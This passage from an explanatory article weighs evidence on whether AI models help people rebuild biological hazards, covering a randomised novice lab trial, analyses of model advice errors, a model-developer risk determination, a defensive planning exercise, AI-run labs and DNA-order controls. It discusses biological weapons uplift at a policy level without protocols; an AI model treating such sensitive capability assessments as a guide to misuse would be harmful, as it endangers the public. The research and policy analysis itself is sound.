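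The number of people able to try rebuilding a hazard may matter more than how fast they can rebuild it. In the invented example of hazard removal, a five-year rebuild time gave an expected 28 years of protection over a 50-year period. If AI cut the rebuild time to two years, expected protection would fall only to 26 years. If AI also tripled the number of attempts, so that one began every ten years on average instead of every 30, it would fall to 12 years.

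Nuclear disarmament may be less vulnerable to AI than reductions in biological risk are, because faster design work would not speed up the production of bomb material. Biological work has no equally slow step, so skill may be a larger part of the barrier.

#### A trial with novices

Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine a trial that found AI could guide school students through making smallpox. He said such a result might justify pausing AI development if the pause would actually keep the ability from attackers, although he would prefer to control the supply of materials. Later that year, researchers tested a much safer version of the question.

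For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together the tasks represented the skills needed to make a virus from a known sequence. The AI companies' usual filters against dangerous biology requests were off.

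The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6 per cent). The difference is one person, so it is no evidence that AI made participants worse and only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

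The researchers then combined results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best single estimate is therefore a modest benefit, but the effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. People with AI also got further through the work, with a larger share of them succeeding at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

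The results suggest that people can learn some laboratory skills without personal teaching. More than half of the internet group grew cells to the required standard, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Videos can show techniques that are hard to describe in writing, so the tacit knowledge barrier may have been weakening before chatbots existed.

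#### Newer models and more skilled users

The participants used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 only near the end. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied records of the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so missing hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A new trial might show a larger benefit, but participants would still have to carry out the advice correctly.

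Some biosecurity specialists think people already trust this barrier too much. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which makes their judgement useful but does not test what beginners can do. Few participants in the trial completed the central tasks in eight weeks. A determined person could spend much longer, but would also have to obtain equipment and materials that the trial provided.

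In June 2026, Anthropic warned about more capable users, saying that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It treated the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of a higher threshold, the ability to replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

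The strongest evidence for concern came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the pairs included an expert in plant disease, but two of the other three produced better plans than any pair with an expert. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

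This suggests that AI can sometimes replace specialist knowledge, but the sample was only six pairs, no pair worked without AI for comparison, and the pairs produced plans rather than laboratory results. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, every team's plan had critical gaps. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 rarely produced truly new approaches and sometimes carried out plans whose flaws it had already identified. Users also needed considerable expertise to get its best work.

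The results of the trial and Anthropic's exercises are consistent if AI currently helps trained people more than beginners. In that case, rebuild times would fall first for states or organised groups with some scientists. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic later judged the next version, Mythos 5.1, to be below the higher threshold as well. It notes that such judgements depend heavily on exercises with human experts, which are hard to repeat for every new model.

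Automation could eventually replace some of the handwork as well. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the instruments. Users need less practical skill, but people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and did not test whether beginners could do dangerous work.

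Controls on materials can still protect people when skill becomes a weaker barrier. A supplier that refuses a dangerous DNA order stops the buyer whether the instructions came from an AI model, a video or a colleague. In November 2026 the United States introduced rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts cautiously praised, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. Both measures need continuing work because suppliers have to check each order and the laboratory will have to test new models as they appear.
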